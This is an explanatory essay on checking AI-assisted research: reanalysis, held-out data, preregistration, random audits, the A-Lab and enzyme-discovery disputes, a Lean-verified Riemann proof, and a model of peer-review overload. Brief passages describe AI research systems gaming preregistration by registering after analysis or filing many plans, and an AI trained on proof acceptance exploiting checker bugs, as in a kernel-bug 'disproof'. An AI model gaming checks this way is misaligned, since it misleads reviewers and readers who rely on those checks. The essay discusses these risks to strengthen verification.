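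Rerunning code with new random seeds is a slightly different test from rerunning it with the original ones. Many machine learning methods start from random settings, so their scores vary between runs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten seeds will be about 1.5 points above the average. A reviewer who runs the code with ten new seeds can see whether the reported score was typical or lucky. The original seeds are still useful, because without them a reviewer who gets a lower score can't tell whether the authors were lucky or their code never produced the reported number.

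### Reanalysing the raw data

In a reanalysis, someone else starts from the original measurements and writes a new analysis, ideally without looking at the first one. In the example, a statistician would go back to the hospital's files and decide which patients to include and how to measure a response. Those files would include the dates on the blood samples, so the statistician would have a good chance of noticing that the samples came too late.

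The reanalysis only works if it starts from the raw data. If the system provides a cleaned table with one marker value per patient, it has already removed the dates, and the statistician will probably repeat the system's mistake. A second AI system can do the reanalysis, but if it uses the same language model, it may clean the data in the same way.

Reanalysis cannot correct data that were wrong from the start. If the hospital's machine misread the marker, the raw files will contain the misreadings. Reanalysis also cannot settle a question that the data leave open, which is why Fa and Culjak's falsification-first standard ends in an experiment. If two competent analysts disagree, the reader learns that the finding depends on choices in the analysis, but not which choice was right.

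### Data the system never saw

Someone other than the system's developers can withhold part of the data until the system's method is final, then run the method on that data once and publish the score.

Testing on new questions with hidden answers is the best protection against picking the luckiest of many attempts. In the earlier calculation, the best of 40 equally good methods scored 82.7% on average, although each was really 80% accurate. On 1,000 new questions, the selected method would reach 82.7% only about 2% of the time. The protection weakens with repeated use, because each score that the holder of the answers reveals gives the system some information about them.

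Hidden data from the same source usually have the same faults. If the hospital held back data from 500 of its own patients, their blood samples would also have been taken after treatment, and the marker would pass the test. Data from another hospital would be a harder test. A language model may also have been trained on the hidden data, so the safest test data are those collected after training ended.

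Developers can also withhold literature published after a chosen date. BioDisco's developers compared the biomedical hypotheses it proposed with later papers that they had withheld from it. Ding and colleagues consider this the strongest test of biomedical ideas. But it can confirm only ideas that someone else later published, and those are unlikely to be the most surprising ones.

### Plans registered in advance

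A researcher can deposit a dated plan with a public registry before collecting the data. The plan states the hypothesis, the number of patients, the criteria for excluding patients, the measure of success and the analysis that will decide the question. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper. If the plan named one marker and the paper reports another, the researcher may have tested many markers and reported the one with the best result.

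Registration does not improve a bad plan. A plan to measure the marker after treatment would produce a properly registered but useless result. People can also depart from their registered plans, and others will find out only if someone compares the plan with the final report.

AI research systems create two loopholes in preregistration. A system can run the analysis first and then register the successful version as a prediction. It can also register many plans, since writing them takes almost no effort. If it registers 40 plans to test effects that do not exist, the chance that at least one succeeds at the 5% level is 87%, and the paper can then cite a plan that was registered before the analysis. A registry can close the first loophole by accepting only plans for data that do not exist yet, and the second by listing every plan from the same laboratory next to the one the paper cites. Anthropic's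 second study of automated researchers similarly used fixed advance papers and a leaderboard of all methods.

Researchers doing exploratory work cannot register a hypothesis about a pattern they have not yet noticed. Once they notice one, they can register the experiment they intend to use to test it.

### Replication by another laboratory

In a replication, a second laboratory recruits its own patients, takes its own blood samples and measures them on its own machines. This can reveal problems that all the other methods miss, including a faulty machine and, if the second laboratory takes blood before treatment, the mistake with the dates.

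One replication can be strong evidence under the ratio rule from the first section. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being true, and a replication succeeds 80% of the time if the effect is real and 5% of the time if it is not. A success raises the chance that the finding is true to 94%. A failure lowers it to 17% rather than close to zero, because a replication of a real effect fails 20% of the time. Small replications of real effects fail more often, so one failed small replication is only weak evidence against a finding.

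A failed replication can also mean that the second laboratory lacked some skill that the first had never written down. Copying the original protocol exactly may repeat its mistakes, but if the staff change the protocol and the effect disappears, they won't know whether the effect was false or the change destroyed it. It helps to do both an exact replication and a modified one.

Two laboratories may be less independent than they look if they use the same faulty test kit, or the same AI system to plan the experiment and analyse the results. Laboratories that share an AI system in this way rely on the same reasoning, even though they study different patients.

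### Random deep audits

An auditor examines one project in depth by reading the logs, rerunning the code, tracing numbers back to the instrument and asking the people involved what they did. This can uncover discarded attempts and undisclosed changes of dataset, but not runs that nobody logged. Nobody can audit every paper, so a journal or funder could audit a small random sample.

Auditing papers at random has two advantages over investigating only suspicious ones. Authors cannot avoid an audit by writing a paper that looks normal, and the results can be used to estimate how common faults are in the papers that were not chosen. If a journal randomly audits 60 of its 2,000 papers and finds serious faults in 12, the share of all its papers with serious faults is probably between 12% and 32%. The true share may be higher, since auditors miss some faults.

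Audits deter faulty papers less than one might hope. If a journal audits 5% of papers and an audit detects a serious fault 80% of the time, a faulty paper has a 4% chance of exposure. To deter an author who weighs only expected gains and losses, the penalty for exposure would have to be more than 24 times the gain from an undetected faulty paper. An AI system has no career to lose, so the penalty would have to fall on the company or laboratory that submitted the work.

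Auditors can also step in while the work is under way. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that review at the end of the process is inadequate, and that people who examine logs and code along the way can find problems earlier if the volume does not overwhelm them. They also tested whether an agent would ask for help. Over ten research tasks, an agent that was given a tool for asking its user questions, and encouraged to use it, asked one question. When the instructions required a question before every action, it asked 92. The agent received only an automatic reply telling it to continue, so the test does not show how useful real answers would be. But it suggests that auditors should decide for themselves when to look, instead of waiting for the system to alert them.

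### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab, the automated laboratory whose 41 "new" compounds Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop rejected, physically checked every product. Its robots mixed and heated powders, then put each product in an X-ray diffractometer. X-rays scatter off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks that helps identify it. Software then looked for the crystals whose calculated patterns best matched the measured one.

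Palgrave and Schoop objected to the laboratory's interpretation of these patterns. They considered the automated fits unreliable and pointed to a problem called disorder. The laboratory's targets came from calculations that gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real materials, two similar elements often share the same positions at random, and the result is frequently a known compound. The ordered and disordered crystals can have very similar patterns that differ only in some weak peaks. Software that has only the ordered version for comparison may report a match, and the laboratory then counts a known compound as new.

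The measurement was independent, but interpreting it relied on a fingerprint supplied by the same kind of calculation that had proposed the compound. If the calculation ignored disorder, the prediction and the check would be wrong in the same way. Ding and colleagues cite the A-Lab as a case in which success depended on trustworthy identification. They also warn that if an automated laboratory's instruments cannot register the feature that matters, it can misidentify a crystal and have no way to detect the error.

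The missing check was a reanalysis of the diffraction patterns by a crystallographer who also considered known, disordered compounds. The A-Lab's own team could have arranged this before submitting the paper, and *Nature*'s referees could have asked for it. At one day per compound, checking all 41 would have taken about eight weeks, longer than the robots needed to make them. But a random sample would have been enough to reveal a problem. If 20 of the 41 identifications were wrong, checking five at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake. If Palgrave and Schoop are right that none of the compounds was new, checking any one of them would have been enough.

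The correction affects only part of the claims about the A-Lab. A robot that makes known compounds without help can still be useful to chemists, and the critique does not establish how well the A-Lab does this.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced that the company's AI agents had found a system it compared to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted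 by Claude model* reports, and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA next to an unusual reverse transcriptase gene and filed a report. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already made essentially the same finding. The team had not published it, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and other material with Claude through his private account. The dispute involves several claims, and each needs a different check.

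The claim that the DNA pattern exists is the best supported. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describe a family of these enzymes in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Next to the enzyme's gene are a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anyone with the sequences can look for the repeats. The agents had searched so many genes that some odd-looking pattern was bound to turn up, so it matters that the team also tested this one on new evidence. They found that the repeats are highly active during infection and appear as separate units. Mestre's complaint also supports the claim, since his team apparently found the same pattern without Anthropic's help.

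The system's function is unknown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results do not demonstrate gene editing or show in any detail what is happening. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre says that the system is nothing like CRISPR and belongs to a known class called retrons, in which the enzyme makes DNA from an RNA template. An experiment on function is still missing. A laboratory could, for example, change the sequence of one repeat and see whether the enzyme's product changes with it. Anthropic's biologists or Mestre's former group could do this, but a result from a laboratory with no stake in the dispute would be more convincing.

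Searching the published literature is a useful but incomplete check on whether a finding is new. It can catch copying, and Emami and colleagues cite an expert review that found noticeable plagiarism in 36% of papers by language models and AI research systems. But no search of journals and preprint servers could have turned up Mestre's work, which he dates to 2022. Mestre told elDiarioAR that he heard about Anthropic's announcement from other experts who knew his work, so Anthropic might have learned of the work by showing a draft to a few people who study these enzymes. A neutral specialist could now compare Mestre's dated files with Anthropic's sequences and judge whether they describe the same system.

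If they do, the question is whether Claude found it independently. Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic used his work, but he raises the possibility that his material reached the model through training. Claude's success would then be poor evidence of its ability to make discoveries, as when test questions leak into training data. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported Anthropic's statement that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. Outsiders cannot confirm this because only Anthropic has the training data and the access logs. An auditor accepted by both sides could search them for passages from the dissertation, or for "jumbotrons", the name Mestre's team gave the system.

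Yoon and colleagues present session transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA directly and recognises the unusual repeats, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence makes it less likely that Claude simply recalled a description. But the company that made the claim also chose and interpreted the evidence, and a model that had read about such repeats might still look at the DNA before reporting them.

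Mestre thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic's phrase "only high-level direction" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that the paper's lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Finkelstein also counts four senior molecular biologists among its six authors. Their choice of reverse transcriptases was a form of expert guidance, since this family of enzymes has yielded many biotechnology tools, but it doesn't show that they knew what the agents would find. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks giving an AI system such a broad instruction is a real change from asking it to analyse a particular dataset.

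An outside group could test how much the guidance mattered by repeating the search several times, if Anthropic shared its exact prompts and a record of everything its staff did to the data beforehand. If the agents kept singling out the same system after a general instruction, detailed steering probably would not explain the original result. If they did so only once in 20 searches, luck or undisclosed guidance probably played a large part. The group would have to use the original version of the model without internet access, because newer models may have been trained on reports of the discovery.

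## Proofs that computers can check and people cannot follow

A claim in mathematics can pass a much stricter test than a claim about an enzyme. A proof checker tests every logical step of a proof written in a formal language, and the result does not depend on how well anyone presents or understands the argument. In November 2026, mathematicians used such programs to certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in their field. Nobody, including the mathematician who released the proof, could fully explain it.

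### How a proof checker works

The proof checker in this case was Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. Its users first write a theorem as a formal statement, in which every term has an exact definition. Most of the definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.

Take the theorem that the square of an even number is even. Calling *n* even means that *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. Given this *k*, a formal proof has to supply another whole number that does the same job for *n*². It supplies 2*k*², and the checker replaces *n* with 2*k* and confirms that

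$$(2k)^2 = 2 \times (2k^2)$$

If the proof had supplied *k*² instead, the two sides would not match and the checker would reject it.

Longer proofs use shortcuts, such as an instruction to simplify an expression. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes how two layers of software handle them. A large program called the elaborator expands each shortcut into elementary steps, and the kernel then checks those steps. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by ammkrn, describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery for Lean's logic. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so only the kernel has to be free of errors. The kernel should also reject an AI system's mistakes, so the system can propose thousands of flawed arguments without doing any harm.

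Every proof also starts from assumptions. Lean has three standard axioms, which let a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, merge objects that some relation counts as equivalent, and pick an element from any non-empty collection. Users can add more, but a single false axiom is enough to prove anything. Someone who assumed that 0 = 1, for example, could prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. According to the *Axioms* chapter of its manual, Lean tracks the axioms each proof uses, so a reader can easily find one that does not belong.

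### What if the checker is wrong?

The kernel is software and has had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker written separately by other programmers. The proof was invalid. It exploited a bug in the kernel and, as the release notes from Lean (2026) explain, an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a short demonstration of the kernel bug, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian.

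Separately written checkers normally give good protection against bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

This protection is much weaker against deliberate attacks. Someone who looks for weaknesses can write a single proof that exploits a flaw in each checker, as Kumar did. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted has a similar incentive, and might find such an exploit without being asked. Lean's manual therefore separates honest proof attempts from those that may be deceptive. It reserves its strictest procedure for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes and proofs by "unaligned AI".

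### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot confirm that this statement means what its author intended.

Suppose that someone wants to prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. They write:

$$\text{For every } N \text{ there are primes } p, q > N \text{ with } (p-q)^2 \le 4$$

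The proof takes any prime above *N* and uses it as both *p* and *q*. Their difference is zero, so the condition holds and the checker accepts the proof. Every step is valid, but the formal statement mistakenly omits the requirement that *p* and *q* be different. The proof therefore shows only that there are infinitely many primes, which has been known since Euclid.

The author then adds the condition *p* ≠ *q*, and the statement now looks right to a mathematician. But in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 101 − 1009 equals 0. Any two different primes therefore satisfy the statement if the smaller one comes first, and the checker again accepts a worthless proof. To notice this, a reader has to know how Lean defines subtraction.

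In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an important question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the proof passed Lean's checks, including checkers that community members had built, but mathematicians still disputed whether it answered the original question, which no proof checker can determine.

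People can usually read a theorem's statement even if they could never read its proof. To check that the statement says what it is meant to say, they have to read it, the definitions it uses, and the definitions behind those. A longer proof does not add to this work.

### How mathematicians checked the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written ζ(*s*), whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, while a standard formula due to Gauss gives about 78,627, an error of 129. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to *x* never grows much faster than √*x*, which for a million is 1,000. Mathlib's version of it says, in ordinary notation:

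$$\zeta(s) = 0,\; s \ne 1,\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The hypothesis leaves out the negative even numbers, which mathematicians have long known are zeros of the zeta function. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there. The condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes that point without leaving out any genuine zero.

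Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described this formal statement well before anyone had a proof, so Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, did not choose the statement his proof had to establish. Loeffler and Stoll also used the underlying definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on arithmetic progressions, a classical theorem about primes. That proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been wrong.

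Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks. On 20 November 2026, he released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka goes through the answers.

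| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Is the statement the right one? | It is the definition already in Mathlib, which Alpöge did not write |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | A comparison tool from Lean's developers confirmed that it does |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Every checker accepted it, and it uses only the three standard axioms |

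The last question is the hardest to answer with confidence, especially after the false disproof in July. As ammkrn notes, anyone who runs a separate checker still relies on Lean's logic, the checker's programmers and the compiler that built it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the communities reduced these risks. They ran several checkers written in different languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities also checked an export of the proof that could not run any malicious code the original files might have contained.

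Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file. Two proof checkers accepted the proof, Nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). This is a useful test of the definitions because an equivalent statement about the primes would probably not have followed if Mathlib had defined the zeta function wrongly.

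Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, but not every wider version of the conjecture.

### Making the proof readable

At 50 lines to a page, Alpöge's code would fill about 350,000 pages. His attempt to have it written out in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. One team of mathematicians compressed the code to about 76,000 lines and said it was correct, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. The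 shorter version would still fill about 1,500 pages, but a group of specialists could divide up the reading.

An earlier result gives some reason for optimism. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* recounts that within a few weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had reduced the argument to half a page. But shortening an argument that much requires understanding it. The mathematician Terence Tao calls the knowledge that surrounds a proof its "penumbra", which human authors normally pick up from months of failed attempts. They learn which steps matter and which are routine, and write accordingly, but Claude did much of the exploring for the proof discussed here.

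Mathematicians have some idea of the method. Alpöge's note, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, traces it to Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar result for function fields, where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Stepanov built a function that vanishes many times over at each of the points he wanted to count, which limits how many such points there can be. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. Alpöge steered the work towards imitating it with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude then suggested the length of the chain, which for a sum over the primes up to *X* is √*X*. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Rubinstein has published a draft explanation of the methods for other mathematicians.

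### What mathematicians know

Hardwig argued that a chain of people who rely on one another has to end with someone who holds the evidence. Here, nobody at the end of the chain has followed the whole argument, and almost nobody has been persuaded by it, because almost nobody has read it. Mathematicians' evidence is instead that several programs accept the proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. The community's acceptance is therefore much better evidence that the theorem is true than a referee's approval of an elegant paper would be.

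Mathematicians can already use the result. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis or its generalised form, and those that need only the cases now proved are now unconditional. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller showed that a certain fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake if the generalised hypothesis is true for Dirichlet L-functions. People can now trust the test without knowing anything about theta lifts.

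Mathematicians cannot yet do much with the proof. By de Regt's criterion, someone who understood it could say roughly how its method would fare on a related problem without working through all the details. Alpöge expects the method to extend further, but has admitted that his own summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said James Maynard of the University of Oxford, according to Hindustan Times.

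### Should Alpöge have released it?

Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal said that Alpöge should have written an understandable explanation first, and Radziwiłł said that the proof does not explain at all why the theorem is true. These objections concern the purpose of mathematics and what authors owe their readers, and give no reason to doubt the theorem.

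Conrad had been the doctoral adviser of Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on his own proof for almost 12 years without AI. Masullo's unfinished draft of more than 900 pages came out the same day. Conrad considers it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, but Masullo says it is not fit for submission. Specialists have confirmed that Alpöge's code works, although they cannot read it. They have not confirmed that Masullo's more readable draft works.

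Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended the release, although he tells his students that understanding is the goal. He borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In this analogy, Hindustan Times reports, Alpöge had picked out the one book that contains the proof and never presented himself as its author in the usual way. Calegari concluded that work on the hypothesis could now start. Tao noted that mathematicians at least have a human author to consult.

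According to Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann*, Alpöge feels guilty about releasing the result without an explanation, but thought it would be improper to publish an unreadable text by an AI system. He has promised to write the argument out properly. Waiting until then would have kept a true and useful theorem from others, who can now help to explain it.

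This defence works only because a checker had already done what Gusev and Bernal Neira call the first check, which readers expect an author to have made. If Alpöge had released the 250,000 pages of text without code, he would have been asking other people to find out whether he had proved anything. An author in biology or economics who publishes an AI system's argument without understanding it asks the same of other people.

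### The four-colour theorem and the meaning of proof

Philosophers discussed a similar case in the 1970s. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that every map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, and used a computer to show that none of these could occur in the smallest map needing more than four colours. The computation took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could check it by hand.

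Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), held that a proof should be convincing, possible to formalise, and possible for a person to survey, which means reading it through and taking it in. Nobody could survey Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had to change what they meant by a proof to accept the theorem, because their belief now rested partly on an experiment with a machine. He imagined a community of mathematicians on Mars who eventually accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof, because Simon is a mathematical genius. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, even if there are better reasons to trust the computer.

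A proof checker solves the practical half of this problem. Appel and Haken's programs did one job, and a reader had to trust code that hardly anyone else had used. A proof checker relies instead on a small kernel that thousands of unrelated proofs have tested. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the entire four-colour proof, including the computer search, that the proof checker Coq accepted. Checkers also remove the need to trust an authority like Simon. Claude is a good candidate for Simon's role, but no step of the Riemann proof relies on Claude's word.

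Tymoczko's point still holds, since belief in the Riemann hypothesis does rest on what some machines did in November 2026. This is less troubling than it sounds because belief in long human proofs also rests on fallible observation. When Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson submitted a proof about the densest way to stack spheres, twelve referees spent four years on it and declared themselves 99% certain. From 2003 to 2014, Hales led an effort to have computers check the whole proof. The philosopher Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that being able to survey a proof is only a way of checking it, not part of what makes it a proof. If Teller is right, a kernel is a better way of checking, and mathematicians have not changed what they mean by a proof.

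### Proof as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), which argued against plans to prove software correct by computer. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a published proof because colleagues read it, discuss it, find simpler versions, generalise it and use it in other work, and find errors as they do so. The proof does not establish the theorem by itself. They thought a machine's proof was too long and dull for anyone to do any of this, so they saw little reason to believe one that ended with the word "verified".

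They turned out to be wrong about establishing truth. The checks on the Riemann proof give more confidence than decades of discussion would have, and they would catch a false step anywhere in its 17 million lines. They were also too pessimistic about readers. People who would never look at a proof that a payroll program works quickly began shortening and explaining this one.

Their argument about specifications also still holds. People's requirements for a program are informal, so someone has to translate them into a formal specification, and no formal proof can show that the translation is right. The twin prime example shows the same problem in mathematics. The social process they described was essential there, but it checked the statement and the software instead of the argument. Specialists had reviewed Mathlib's definitions and used them in other proofs, and dozens of people compiled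 the code and compared results. A newly invented definition in an obscure field would not have had this scrutiny, so a checker's approval of a theorem about it would be weaker evidence that the intended result had been proved.

### What Thurston wanted from a proof

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston thought that producing theorems was only part of how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He believed the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people also wanted to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. A kernel cannot provide that understanding, because it accepts any valid proof, whether or not people can follow it.

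Formal proofs can still help people who are trying to understand. In 2020, Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He had lingering doubts about it, and Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that nobody else knew the area well enough to settle them. According to a presentation from Lean, Johan Commelin's team used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. A mathematician who shortens the Riemann proof can likewise delete a step and find out at once whether the rest still holds. Scholze, though, had his own ideas about why his theorem should be true and could explain them to the team.

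As a young man, Thurston proved theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that others left the field, although plenty of good problems remained. He later thought he had given people answers when they wanted ways of thinking. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much of his time teaching his methods, and the subject grew. Claude can produce theorems far faster than Thurston could. Whether number theorists now take up the new method or leave the area will probably depend on how soon someone can teach it to them.

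## When findings arrive faster than people can check them

Two proof checkers took about half an hour in total to check the Riemann proof. Ordinary scientific papers have no such checker, so a specialist who wants to test a paper's main claim has to find the evidence, work out what the argument assumes and perhaps rerun the code, which can take days. Until recently, writing a plausible paper also took a lot of time and expertise. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues that this effort acted as a rough filter, and that AI has weakened the filter without reducing the work of checking by a similar amount.

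### How fast submissions are growing

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, changed its rules for 2027, and its *Explaining the New Policies* gives submission figures to show why. ICLR received 12,000 papers for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to the document. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list showed 1,665 in November 2026.

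| Conference | Field | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Machine learning | 200% |
| STOC 2027 | Theory of computing | About 110% |
| ITCS 2027 | Theory of computing | 66% |
| SODA 2027 | Algorithms | 50% |
| CVPR 2026 | Computer vision | 24% |

AI-written papers are probably not the only cause of the growth in submissions. Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports that CVPR's submissions have more than doubled in five years, to 16,092, and much of that growth reflects interest in the field. But a conference has to find reviewers whatever the cause. ICLR's 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 received 76,139 reviews, or about 3.9 each. At that rate, 60,000 papers would need about 234,000 reviews.

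### Verification pressure

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, the source of the earlier model of how authors divide their effort, also has a model of how much a venue can check. A venue is any conference or journal that selects papers. Let *R* be the number of claims it receives in a period, *C* the hours needed to check one, and *B* the hours that qualified people can give. Verification pressure is

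$$\Lambda = \frac{R \times C}{B}$$

If the pressure Λ is 1 or less, the venue can check every claim. Above 1, it can check only a share *q* = 1/Λ of them. With 2,000 claims, 10 hours per check and 10,000 hours available, Λ is 2 and *q* is 0.5.

The hours in *C* are adjusted for how decisive the check is. Ten hours count as ten if the check settles the matter and as 20 if it is only half as decisive. A long mathematical proof can therefore put less pressure on a venue than a simulation that runs in an afternoon but may not resemble the real world.

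The model then asks how closely the scores that papers receive follow their true merit. If a reviewer checks a paper, the score equals its merit. Otherwise, the reviewer judges by appearances, and the score is the merit plus a random error. Let *r* be the variance of that error divided by the variance of merit among the submissions. The paper derives

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1-q)^2\, r}}$$

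With *q* at 0.5 and *r* at 4, the correlation is 0.71.

This figure is too optimistic for most real reviewing. The formula gives every paper an average of the two kinds of judgement, as if a reviewer had half-checked each one. If reviewers instead check half of the papers properly and the other half not at all, (1 − *q*) enters without the square:

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1-q)\, r}}$$

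The correlation is then 0.58. It is lower because halving an error cuts its variance to a quarter, while removing the error from half of the papers cuts the average variance only to a half. Merit explains 50% of the variation in scores in the first case and 33% in the second, which are the squares of the correlations.

The table keeps the same 10,000 hours and lets the number of claims grow.

| Claims | Pressure | Share checked | Correlation, averaged judgements | Correlation, checked or not |
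|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 25% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 6,000 | 6 | 17% | 0.51 | 0.48 |

In the last column, the correlation drops by 0.42 when the number of claims rises from 1,000 to 2,000, but by only another 0.10 when it rises from 2,000 to 6,000. The correlation never falls below 0.45 in this example, because appearances still carry some information about merit. A venue that already checks few papers may therefore notice little change in the quality of its decisions when submissions triple.

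The correlation also falls when papers differ less in merit, as they tend to in a mature field where each new method improves on the last by a fraction of a percent. If the variance of merit halves and reviewers' errors stay the same size, *r* rises from 4 to 8. The second formula then gives a correlation of 0.45 for a venue that checks half of its papers, down from 0.58, with no change in reviewers' effort.

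### When authors stop investing in truth

So far, the errors are random and the authors do nothing to exploit them. In the effort model, however, authors weigh *f*′(*e*), the extra payoff from a little more honest work, against (1 − *q*)γ, the payoff from polish. They stop investing in truth altogether if

$$(1-q)\gamma \ge f'(0)$$

This means that even the first hour of honest work pays no better than an hour of polish.

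The earlier example never reaches this point, because the first bit of honest work there has an unlimited return. Suppose instead that *f*′(*e*) = 2 − *e*, so the return on honest work starts at 2 and falls to 1 once all the effort goes to truth. With 2,000 claims and γ at 2, the return on polish is 1, and authors put all their effort into truth. With 4,000 claims, the share checked falls to 25%, the return on polish rises to 1.5, and authors move half their effort to polish. A writing tool that doubles γ to 4 does more harm, because even with 2,000 claims it raises the return on polish to 2, and authors stop working on truth entirely.

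The condition does not include the venue's reputation or *r*. A conference may have earned its prestige when reviewers could check most submissions, so authors cannot infer from that prestige what kind of work is rewarded now. The paper therefore calls high prestige a lagging indicator. It also warns against training AI reviewers to imitate the past decisions of prestigious conferences, because they would copy the scores without the checking that once made them reliable.

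### A game between authors and reviewers

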